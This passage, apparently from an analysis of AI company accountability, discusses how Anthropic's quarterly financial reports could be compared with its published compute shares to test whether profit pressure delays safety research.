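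Anthropic now has to publish its financial results every quarter. These will show its total research spending and may reveal changes in its commitments, its legal risks or the founders' voting power. They don't have to list safety research separately, so someone would have to compare them with the compute shares that Anthropic has promised to publish. Given Madsen's finding about airlines close to their profit goals, the quarters in which Anthropic only just meets investors' expectations are probably the best ones to check first. If safety research's share of compute repeatedly falls in those quarters and METR finds no technical reason for it, the case that profit delays the research will be much stronger.
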